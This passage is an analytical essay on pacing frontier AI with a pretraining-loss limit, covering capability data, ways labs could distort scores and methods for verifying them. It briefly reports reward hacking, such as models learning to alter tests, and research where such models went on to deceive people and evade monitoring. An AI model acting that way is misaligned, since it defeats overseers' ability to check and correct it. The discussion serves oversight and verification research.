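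Testing the finished product's perplexity would not capture these gains either. Post-training optimises for good answers, not for predicting other people's text, so a product can give better answers even as its loss on ordinary files rises.

### Kaplan's comparisons

Kaplan's first objection is that a loss limit misses all of this. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index scores below come from his article, as reported by oaoage.

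| Model | Loss, on its own lab's scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises by 22 points while the loss falls by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic estimates that its own best models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, improved by about 13.6 points a year on this index. At that pace, a 22-point gain would take more than a year and a half.

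GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a loss limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) points out that such a limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. For example, a limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but let OpenAI build o3.

The same figures also show that a lower loss helps. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher, and neither is a reasoning model. If that ratio held more widely, OpenAI would have had to lower the loss by about 0.06 to gain the 22 points that separate o3 from GPT-4o. At the rate of 0.022 a year that Cotra and Denain found before 2026, this would have taken nearly three years. The estimate is only rough because it is based on two models with different post-training.

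The three Claude models span eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025. They gained 10 points at nearly constant loss, or 15 points a year. Over this short period, Anthropic's models improved at about their normal pace with almost no help from pretraining, at least as measured by loss.

Anthropic's choice of benchmarks affects the size of all these gaps. Most benchmarks consist of problems with definite answers, which suit reasoning models. An index that gave more weight to writing or general knowledge would probably put GPT-4.5 closer to o3. It is much less likely that any reasonable index would put GPT-4o level with o1.

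*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an assessment for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists four challenges that OpenAI's Pachocki himself names. One is that advances can come from outside pretraining. The others are that labs are hard to compare, that a loss is hard to relate to any evaluation people could act on, and that the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

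### The plateau as a test case

The flat stretch of OpenAI's curve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 roughly shows what progress under a limit could look like. Over much of that period, AI capabilities across the field improved faster than before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

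A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would therefore have done little to restrain OpenAI for most of those years, except with GPT-4.5. The comparison is imperfect because the index tracks the best model from any company, and other companies, including Anthropic, were still improving their pretraining.

Rules based on computing power had already faced a similar problem. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new laws largely assumed AI would advance through larger-scale pretraining, just as the major companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. According to 凤凰网's report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold lawmakers have used to identify the most advanced models. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan nevertheless thinks computing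 power may still be the most important resource in AI.

Post-training has limits. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is less useful when a good answer can't be defined exactly or takes a long time to emerge, as with the choice of a research topic. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A lab held to a fixed loss might therefore improve its models quickly at programming but slowly at judgment. That would only weakly restrain AI systems that do AI research, because much of the work of building a model is programming.

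### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

Ivanov's study, published on 30 November 2026, quantifies the gains that a limit would not affect. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, each with an available base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Ivanov measured each base model's loss on nine recent datasets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous text. He then fitted a formula of this form:

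predicted ECI = a − b × loss + c × time

The loss is measured on the base model, while the ECI score and release date are those of the finished product. The constant b measures how much a lower loss raises the score, and c measures how much the score rises each year when the loss stays the same. The formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores.

His estimate of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Using Epoch AI's method for its own frontier trend, he estimated that the best open-weight reasoning models improved overall by 13.3 points a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 11.6 to 14.9. c is therefore 52 per cent of the overall rate, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. This agrees with thezvi's remark that perplexity misses "at least half the picture".

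If the ratio applied to the leading labs, it would stretch the time that two years of normal progress takes:

| Share of the normal pace that continues | Time for two years of normal progress |
|---|---|
| 35 per cent | 5.7 years |
| 52 per cent | 3.8 years |
| 75 per cent | 2.7 years |

Ivanov calls it "far from given" that the result would transfer to closed models. He is especially unsure about a world with a limit, where labs could improve models only through post-training and by using more computation when the models run. Labs would move researchers and machines to whatever the limit still allowed, and models would gain more than 6.9 points a year. He therefore presents halving the pace as the most that a limit could achieve.

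The sample also favours post-training less than Kaplan's comparisons do. All 19 models reason before answering, so the study leaves out the gain from moving from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models, which was 15.5 points on Anthropic's index between GPT-4o and o1. A steady yearly rate wouldn't predict the jump from another invention of that size.

The estimate may also be biased in the other direction. The constant c includes everything that changed over time apart from the loss, so it may include gains from training open-weight models on the outputs of stronger closed models. If a limit slowed the closed models, those gains would slow too. "At most halve" is therefore a reasonable reading of the data but not a firm bound.

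The result holds up fairly well within the sample. Large changes to the method, such as using only one lab's models, could change the estimate, but 52 per cent stayed within the error bars every time.

Ivanov argues that a limit would still be worthwhile, because halving the pace of progress is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount of slowing. Pachocki's proposal ties each limit to a milestone in monitoring, so what matters is how much safety research labs can finish before capabilities advance by a given amount. Halving the pace would double the time available for that research.

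How much models improve under a limit also depends on how long it lasts. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which labs train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They judge it good, but not as good as other ways of pacing development. At Ivanov's rates, models would gain about 3.5 points in six months under such a limit, compared with 6.7 without it. They would gain far more under a limit that lasted for years.

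In principle, the labs could compensate by tightening the limit over time. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, each 0.0028 reduction in loss corresponded to a gain of about one point, so offsetting 6.9 points a year would mean raising the minimum loss by about 0.02 a year. A limit of 0.70 would become 0.72 after one year and 0.74 after two. This estimate assumes that a point on Anthropic's index represents about as much improvement as a point on Epoch's. Getting labs to agree would also be hard, because a base model that complied when a lab trained it would violate the limit a year later.

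### Could a limit make AI more dangerous?

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would lead labs to scale up reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes, as quoted by The Rupture Brief.

The danger comes from how reinforcement learning assigns rewards. A developer builds environments that set tasks and score the results. If the scoring is flawed, training also strengthens behaviour that exploits the flaw. For example, a model trained to make a program pass its tests might learn to alter the tests. Pretraining has no comparable score to exploit, because the target is the token that actually came next.

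In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's article, 极客慢生活 (2026) connects this warning to research Anthropic published in November 2025. In that research, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring, even in situations their training had not covered.

Kaplan's own evidence is more limited. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones were among the causes of some recent incidents. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning can go wrong, and that doing more of it carelessly would cause more trouble. It doesn't show that a limit would increase the total risk, and Kaplan's "may" is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows. Showing an increase would require comparing two equally capable systems, one with a weaker base model and more reinforcement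 learning, the other with a stronger base model and less of it.

It is also unclear how much a limit would change labs' behaviour. They were already expanding reinforcement learning without a limit, because it worked. A limit would free some of the computing power and staff now used for pretraining, and labs would probably move part of both to post-training. They could also put more effort into finding and fixing flawed environments, but a perplexity limit would not require them to.

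Lorica also points out that labs can keep looking for better ways to train models while a limit holds. They could test new methods on small models that stay well within the limit, then apply all of them at once when it loosens. If gw's account of OpenAI's 2026 models is right, OpenAI has already done something similar by accident, applying two years of accumulated research at once. Closely spaced limits would reduce the problem. If each new limit were only 0.03 below the last, a lab could not use all its improvements to make a single large jump.

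### Equal loss, different accuracy

Even without any post-training, the base model with the lower loss is not always the one that is right more often. Loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, and Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out the consequences for a simple case. A model answers yes-or-no questions, gets a share a of them right, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ (gamma). Its loss is

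loss = −a × ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) × ln γ

Suppose two models take a test of two-choice questions. Model A is right 70 per cent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.70, so its average loss is 0.61 nats. Model B is right 80 per cent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Each mistake adds 4.6 nats to its total loss, and its average loss is 0.93. It would have to be right 87 per cent of the time to match Model A's loss. If the limit barred average losses below 0.80 on this test, Model A's developer would have to stop, while Model B's developer could carry on with the more accurate model.

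The gap should be smaller for real base models. Pretraining minimises this same loss, which penalises overconfidence, at least on text like the training data. Veličković and colleagues followed many checkpoints of a language model trained to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Choosing by perplexity gave the wrong checkpoint mainly when the test data differed from the training data. This is a concern for a test across labs because the same text will be closer to some models' training data than to others'.

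Veličković and colleagues also prove a result about models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model copies every length of some endless string correctly and with complete certainty, then as the length grows, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. The proof applies to the type of transformer behind most language models, under common ways of encoding each token's position, and assumes that the model always outputs its most probable symbol.

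For example, a model may have to copy a long row of zeros that ends in a single one. The last symbol barely changes the model's probabilities, so the model ends its copy with another zero. The copy is wrong, but only one symbol contributes to the loss. If the loss on that symbol is 7 nats and the string has 1,000 symbols, the average loss rises by 0.007 nats. In experiments, a small model built for the task and Google's Gemma 3 4B both followed this pattern, although Gemma's results were noisier.

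One wrong symbol can stop a program from running, so two base models whose losses differ by less than 0.01 could differ widely in how often they complete a long piece of code. The theorem shows that a given loss doesn't guarantee a given accuracy. It doesn't establish how common such cases are in ordinary text, but the broad link between loss and ability suggests that they don't dominate.

### Why a high loss proves little

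A limit also reverses what a lab has to prove with a perplexity score. When a lab wants to show that its model is good, a low loss on clean text is convincing evidence, because a model can't give high probabilities to the correct next tokens by luck across a long file. If the lab uses its model to compress the million-byte file from the earlier example to 41,000 bytes and then restores it exactly, it has shown that the model predicts at least that well.

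A high loss is much weaker evidence. If the lab only gets the file down to 50,000 bytes, the model may be unable to do better, or the lab may not have got the best out of it. In symbols, let L be the loss the lab measures and L* the lowest loss it could get from the same weights in a fair test. Apart from contamination and sampling error, L can be higher than L* but not lower:

L ≥ L*

A lab complies with a limit of 0.70 if its L* is at least 0.70. A measured loss of 0.68 proves a violation, because L* can't be higher than a measured loss. But a measured loss of 0.72 doesn't prove compliance, because L* could be 0.72, 0.69 or 0.60.

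| Measured loss, with a limit of 0.70 | What it establishes on clean text |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | The model is over the limit |
| 0.72 | The model is within the limit, or the test understates it |

This resembles certifying a car's top speed by asking the manufacturer's own driver to go as fast as possible. Reaching 200 kilometres an hour would prove that the car can go that fast, but if it reaches only 150, the driver may not have pushed it to its limit.

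The losses published so far come from companies with little reason to make their models look weak, but a limit would give them a reason. If a lab's base model had a loss of 0.65 and the lab reported it as 0.70 without being caught, it would hide nearly four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that this would be easy. oaoage reports that a lab's training setup and the evaluation format can both change the number. In 凤凰网's account, Kaplan says that such changes could worsen a model's loss without making the model any weaker, so a lab could evade a limit with almost no sacrifice. Larsen and colleagues also call perplexity gameable, but less so than a rule that asks a lab to "write a viable safety case" (a reasoned argument that a system is safe), because a perplexity limit at least involves a concrete metric.

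A lab could report a misleading score without saying anything false. The choices about context, file boundaries and checkpoints described earlier each have more than one legitimate option, and the options give different losses. By picking the option with the highest loss each time, a lab could report a loss several hundredths above its true one.

### Rules that make a score harder to distort

The simplest safeguard is to fix the scoring protocol before anyone knows which choices would help which lab. Besides the settings already described, the protocol should cover any training on predicting text, whatever a lab calls it. Otherwise a lab could declare its base model finished at 0.70, then continue the same kind of training and call it post-training.

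Because errors in a fair test mostly push the loss up, the rule could count the lowest score from several fair tests instead of the average. Suppose a checkpoint scores 0.72, 0.71 and 0.69 under three permitted settings. Each score is an upper bound on L*, and 0.69 is the tightest, so the model breaches a limit of 0.70. A lab would then gain nothing by adding a test that makes its model look worse. The rule would need an exception for leaked text, since memorised files can make a score too low, and the lab would have to produce evidence of the leak.

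The verifier should also choose the text, and the lab should have to name the checkpoint before it learns what the text is, so that it can't prepare a model to do badly on particular files. Using text from several fields also lets the verifier compare losses between them. In Ivanov's sample, losses on web text and code rose and fell together, so a model with an ordinary loss on prose but an unusually high one on code would stand out. The mismatch could have an innocent cause, such as training mostly on prose, so it would justify more questions rather than an automatic penalty. If a lab understated its model's ability evenly across all kinds of text, the comparison would show nothing unusual.

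If the finished product performs far better than its base model's reported loss would suggest, that loss may be false. By the rough conversion above, reporting a loss 0.05 too high would hide about 18 points of capability. But o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss, and nobody suggests that OpenAI misreported either model's loss. From outside, a breakthrough in post-training can look almost the same as a distorted loss. Even with these rules, someone other than the lab needs to check the reported loss.

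### A second limit, on capabilities

Pachocki's proposal already allows for measurements other than perplexity, and Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit could be part of the regime they would consider best. The obvious addition is a limit on the capabilities of the finished model, tested with its chain of thought and usual tools.

Suppose the labs had required each model to have a loss of at least 0.89 on OpenAI's scale and a score of at most 145 on Anthropic's index.

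| Model | Loss limit of 0.89 | Index limit of 145 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Within | Within | Allowed |
| o1 | Within | Within | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | Over | Within | Stopped |
| o3 | Within | Over | Stopped |

The two limits also apply at different times. A lab can track the loss throughout pretraining and stop before it reaches the limit, but it can measure the index score only after post-training, when the system is already built. However, the index score reflects gains from both reinforcement learning and computation when the model is used, and the limit applies whichever produced them. A lab also wouldn't escape the index limit by distorting its loss.

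A correct answer on a capability test shows that a model can solve the problem, but a wrong answer may mean only that the test didn't bring out the model's full ability. Labs have a commercial reason to show customers what a model they sell can do, so hiding its abilities could lose them business. That reason doesn't apply to a model that a lab uses only internally.

The tests also have to keep up with the models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR rates a task by how long it takes people, but according to Newsroom America, it had to estimate that time for some tasks in its updated test. A limit at that level would depend partly on those estimates. Loss doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to keep it in a combined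 limit.

凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks the measures he wants alongside loss are compatible with a proposal by Amodei. Under that proposal, for a period after training a new model, a lab would not develop stronger AI using internal models that could advance the frontier. Unlike a loss limit, this would slow research on post-training as well as pretraining.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three related figures: how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a lab allocates its computing power. The computing power figures would be especially useful alongside a perplexity limit if labs reported pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. If a lab reached its limit and moved computing power to reinforcement learning, the shift that worries Kaplan, the figures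 would show it, possibly months before a stronger product appeared.

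## How could an outsider check a reported score?

An outsider could check a reported score by repeating the test inside the lab, on text that the lab hasn't seen. This requires little more than the access some evaluators already have. More demanding methods could keep both the model and the text secret, or replace the evaluator's word with a mathematical proof. But no method based on hardware or mathematics alone can show that the lab submitted the right model.

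### Four claims behind one number

Suppose a lab reports a loss of 0.71 for its new base model when the limit is 0.70. An outsider has to confirm four claims before accepting the figure.

| Claim | How it could be false | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab used the agreed text, and the model had not trained on it | The lab swapped some files, or the text leaked | A fingerprint of the files, and text newer than the model |
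| The weights were those of the declared model | The lab scored an earlier checkpoint or a weakened copy | A fingerprint of the weights, matched to training records |
| The calculation followed the protocol | The program altered the probabilities or gave the model too little context | Inspection of the program, and a trial on a model with a known score |
| The lab reported the result unchanged | The lab rounded up, or ran several tests and chose the highest loss | Publication of every run by someone else |

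A false calculation can be hard to spot. Suppose the scoring program multiplies every probability by 0.98 and spreads the remaining 2 per cent evenly over the vocabulary. The probabilities still add up to 1, but the loss rises by almost 0.02, because −ln 0.98 is 0.0202. A model with a loss of 0.69 would then score 0.71 and appear within the limit.

Even if all four claims are true, the same weights might reach a lower loss in another fair test.

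### Why a customer cannot run the test

Customers have no access to the base model, and a chatbot returns only text, not the probability of each token in an existing file. Some APIs also return probabilities, but usually only for the few most likely tokens at each step.

Repeated sampling is a poor substitute for seeing the model's token probabilities. A customer could give the model the start of a file, request the next token 1,000 times and count how often the right one appeared. For a token with a probability of 0.25, the estimate would usually be within 0.03. But a token with a probability of 0.0005 has a 61 per cent chance of never appearing, and the customer would then calculate an infinite loss. A test of 250,000 tokens would also take 250 million requests, and the result would describe a different model from the one whose score was reported.

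The outsider therefore needs the lab's cooperation, which could take four forms.

| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Who reported the score, and that nobody has altered the statement | Only the score | Ready now |
| Embedded evaluators | All four claims, if they have enough access | Company secrets to the evaluators, and usually the test text to the lab | In use for risk assessments |
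| Protected or jointly controlled hardware | That an agreed program scored particular weights on a particular text | Little beyond the score, if the hardware is secure | On sale, but harder to use for the largest models |
| Cryptographic proof | That committed weights gave the stated score | The test text to the lab | Prototype for a related task |

### A signed statement by the lab

A lab signs a statement digitally by using a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. The signature proves that the lab issued the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the score is right.

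The statement is more useful if it includes hashes of the files behind the score. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different string. If the lab signs hashes of the weights, test text, scoring program and full output, it can't quietly replace any of them afterwards. An investigator who gains access a year later can check whether the files still match, and an employee who knows the score is false can point to exactly what the lab claimed.

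This takes almost no effort and reveals no code or weights. It would be a modest improvement, since outsiders now have only the companies' word for the two published curves.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have access to a lab's internal systems. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices and monitor key metrics, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Checking a reported perplexity score would fit easily into that role.

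Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The announcement names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

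Other leading developers made similar commitments in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Apollo tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. It designed this approach for safety claims, but the approach also suits a perplexity score well. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

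To check a score, an evaluator would start with the weights. The training system records when it saved each checkpoint, and the evaluator can compare the file's hash with that record. Labs also log the loss on training text throughout pretraining, because their engineers need it to spot problems. If the declared model's loss were much worse than the log suggests, the lab would need to explain why. Faking the log would be difficult if the lab's own researchers relied on it every day.

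The evaluator can then compare the base model's weights with those of the product the lab says it built from that model. Post-training usually changes the weights much less than pretraining does, so the two sets should be recognisably similar unless the lab has substituted a base model from a different training run. The comparison would be much less reliable for detecting a slightly earlier checkpoint from the right run, so the evaluator would have to use the training records to check for that.

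The evaluator checks the calculation by reading the scoring program and running an open-weight model through it. If outsiders have already measured a loss of 0.95 for that model on the same files, the lab's program should also produce 0.95. A program that blurred every model's probabilities by 2 per cent would give about 0.97. A dishonest lab could write its program to recognise a well-known open-weight model and score it correctly, so the evaluator should use a slightly altered copy whose score the lab doesn't know.

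A small team could do all this in days rather than months, since it is checking one measurement. The main drawback is that both sides would have to expose sensitive material. Evaluators would see training records that rivals would want, and their test files would pass through the lab's machines. Unless the evaluators controlled those machines, they would need new text for the next check, because the lab could have copied the files.

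### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is a useful test of how outside access works. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

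The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Most of the work also took place before Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they mattered to its findings,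 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Freedom to publish a conclusion is less useful if the evaluator can't also publish the evidence. This would be a smaller problem for a perplexity score, because the conclusion is a single number and Anthropic has since published such numbers itself. thezvi quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspects that the unredacted METR report contains Anthropic's loss scores, though he says he has no private information. But a lab would still want to redact the training records that show which checkpoint the evaluator scored, so the public would have to trust the evaluator about that.

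The case also shows that a published number can be true but misleading. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A lab under a perplexity limit could mislead in a similar way by reporting a loss of 0.696 as 0.70. The evaluator should therefore publish the score directly, to the agreed number of decimal places.

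Outside review can also catch ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) examined an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that the company had counted one missing survey response as negative. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but considered the report's evidence inadequate.

A numerical limit would remove one source of disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two people can read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold. If the limit were 0.70 and the reported score were 0.69, they could disagree only about whether the score was measured correctly.

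### Access at other companies and for governments

METR's access has grown quickly. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts of Anthropic's report with and without redactions. For a later review, it received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

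METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. Four rivals accepted the same evaluator at the same time, which is encouraging for a limit across labs.

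Government institutes have also tested models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, apparently without the techniques Anthropic used internally to stop the model from refusing requests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had allowed outside testers to turn its safety filters down or off. METR now works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

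These arrangements mostly concern what finished models can do and how safely companies use them. To check a perplexity score, a verifier would need permission to run a base model on outside text and record its probabilities. That access is narrower, but a lab may find it more sensitive.

### A machine that neither side controls

Confidential computing could keep the weights secret from the evaluator and the text secret from the lab. It relies on processors that encrypt the data in their memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't normally read it. Nvidia has offered this feature on its data-centre chips since the H100. A test could work as follows:

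1. The lab and the text's holder agree on a scoring program and record its hash.
2. The lab encrypts its weights, the holder encrypts the test files, and both load them onto the machine.
3. The processor measures the software it is running and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into it. This step is called attestation.
4. Each party checks that the signed measurement matches the agreed program, then releases its decryption key to that program alone.
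5. The program scores the model, outputs the total loss and erases everything else.

Limiting the output to one number protects both sides. A score between 0 and 2, reported to three decimal places, carries about 11 bits of information, far too little to smuggle out a model or a set of files.

The program is also a problem, because labs keep the software that runs their models secret too. One solution is to split it into two parts. The lab's part would calculate probabilities in a sealed section with no outside connection, and a short public program would look up the probability of each actual token and add up the loss. The public program couldn't detect whether the lab's part had blurred the probabilities, so someone both sides trust would still have to inspect the lab's part or test it with a known model.

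Attestation also depends on the chip maker's keys and on physical security. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers could then extract attestation keys and use them to make an unprotected machine look protected. A lab with the machine in its own building would have months to try a similar attack, so the machine should be in a guarded site that neither party runs.

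Instead of using special chips, the parties could buy ordinary servers from a randomly chosen supplier, inspect them together, run the test in a room without a network connection and destroy the storage drives afterwards. This is slower, but the security is easier to understand.

A 2025 research prototype, Attestable Audits, ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside protected hardware. Leading models are much larger and run across many chips, so the connections between chips need protection too. The bigger obstacle may be persuading a lab to let its model weights, its most valuable file, leave its premises, even in encrypted form.

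### A cryptographic proof of the score

A zero-knowledge proof would let the lab keep its weights on its own machines. The lab can use such a proof to convince an outsider that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used.

The lab begins with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In the simplest version, the lab combines its weights with a long random number and publishes the hash. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, and the lab can't find different weights that would produce the same one. Proof systems use commitments with more structure, so that the lab can later prove facts about the weights inside. The proof then proceeds in four steps:

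1. The lab states publicly that the committed weights, run on a given text under given rules, produce a given total loss.
2. It runs the model, records the intermediate results and commits to those as well.
3. The proof program derives random numbers from a hash of these commitments. The lab can't choose convenient numbers, because changing its results would change the hash.
4. The lab uses the random numbers to produce a short proof that the results are consistent, and the verifier checks it.

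Random numbers make it possible to check a long calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose the lab claims that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 51]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry should be 50. Instead of multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a random pair of numbers, such as (1, 2). Multiplying B by this pair gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by that gives (63, 143). But the lab's claimed product, multiplied by (1, 2), gives (63, 145). The results differ, so the claim is false. The verifier would have missed the error only if the second random number had been 0, which is extremely unlikely when the numbers come from a huge range.

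For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps, while this check takes about 300 million. Real proof systems apply related checks to committed values and add more random numbers to hide the weights.

*ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proofs for a simpler kind of machine learning, sets out three standard requirements for a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier. Knowledge soundness means that a prover cannot convince the verifier without knowing secret values that make the statement true. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about those values except that they make the statement true.

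### What a proof would cost

The most relevant system so far is FlashProve, which Anthropic and academic collaborators released in November 2026. It proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance on one H100 chip. The last column below gives estimates for a test with 400 files totaling a million bytes, or 250,000 tokens. The estimates assume that each file fits into one request and that its proof takes as much storage and checking time as the proof for a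 full request.

| | FlashProve's reported figure | Estimate for a 400-file test |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model | 39 minutes |
| Producing the proofs | 110 tokens a second | 38 minutes |
| Size of the proofs | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 7.5 GB |
| Checking the proofs | 17 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 1.9 hours |

Producing proofs with FlashProve takes at least 72 times as much computation per chip as running the model normally. That would be impractical for a busy chatbot but hardly matters for an occasional test. Even if the proofs for a leading lab's model took ten times as long, one chip could produce them in about six hours. Longer files would need more computation because the model has to take more context into account.

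FlashProve would need some changes because it proves which reply a model gave, whereas a perplexity test needs the probabilities of tokens in an existing text and the sum of their logarithms. Most of the calculation is the same. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that already proves that benchmark scores such as F1 were calculated correctly on a stated dataset, without revealing the model's outputs. Combining the two kinds of proof seems feasible, but proving F1 scores takes much less computation than running a leading model.

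Proof systems also usually work with whole numbers, so they may have to round a model's weights and intermediate results. Rounding can raise the loss slightly, so the labs would need to measure this effect before relying on a proved score that is close to a limit.

Software errors are another risk. The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. A verifier would want independent experts to check that they do before relying on FlashProve.

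A proof also doesn't hide the test text from the lab, which has to read the text to run its model. If the text must stay secret, the lab has to produce the proof on protected hardware. Otherwise the holder of the text can use it only once.

### Proving what was in the training data

A proof of the score wouldn't show whether the lab had trained the model on the test text. In principle, a lab could commit to its training data, prove that training on it produced the committed weights, and prove that the data contained none of the test files. *ZKBoost* does the middle step for XGBoost, which makes predictions with many small decision trees. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists work on larger systems, including zkDL for deep learning and VeriLoRA for fine-tuning language models.

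Pretraining a leading model is a far bigger task. If proofs of training had the same 72-fold overhead as FlashProve, a three-month training run would take 18 years to prove on the same machines. The proof would also rule out only the kinds of copying it tested for, so a paraphrased file might go undetected.

Testing on recent text takes much less work, because nobody has to inspect the training data if the lab commits to its weights before anyone writes the test files. But a lab in the middle of pretraining may not want to wait a month for enough new text, and at OpenAI's 2026 rate its loss would fall by about 0.013 in that time.

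### Keeping the test text secret

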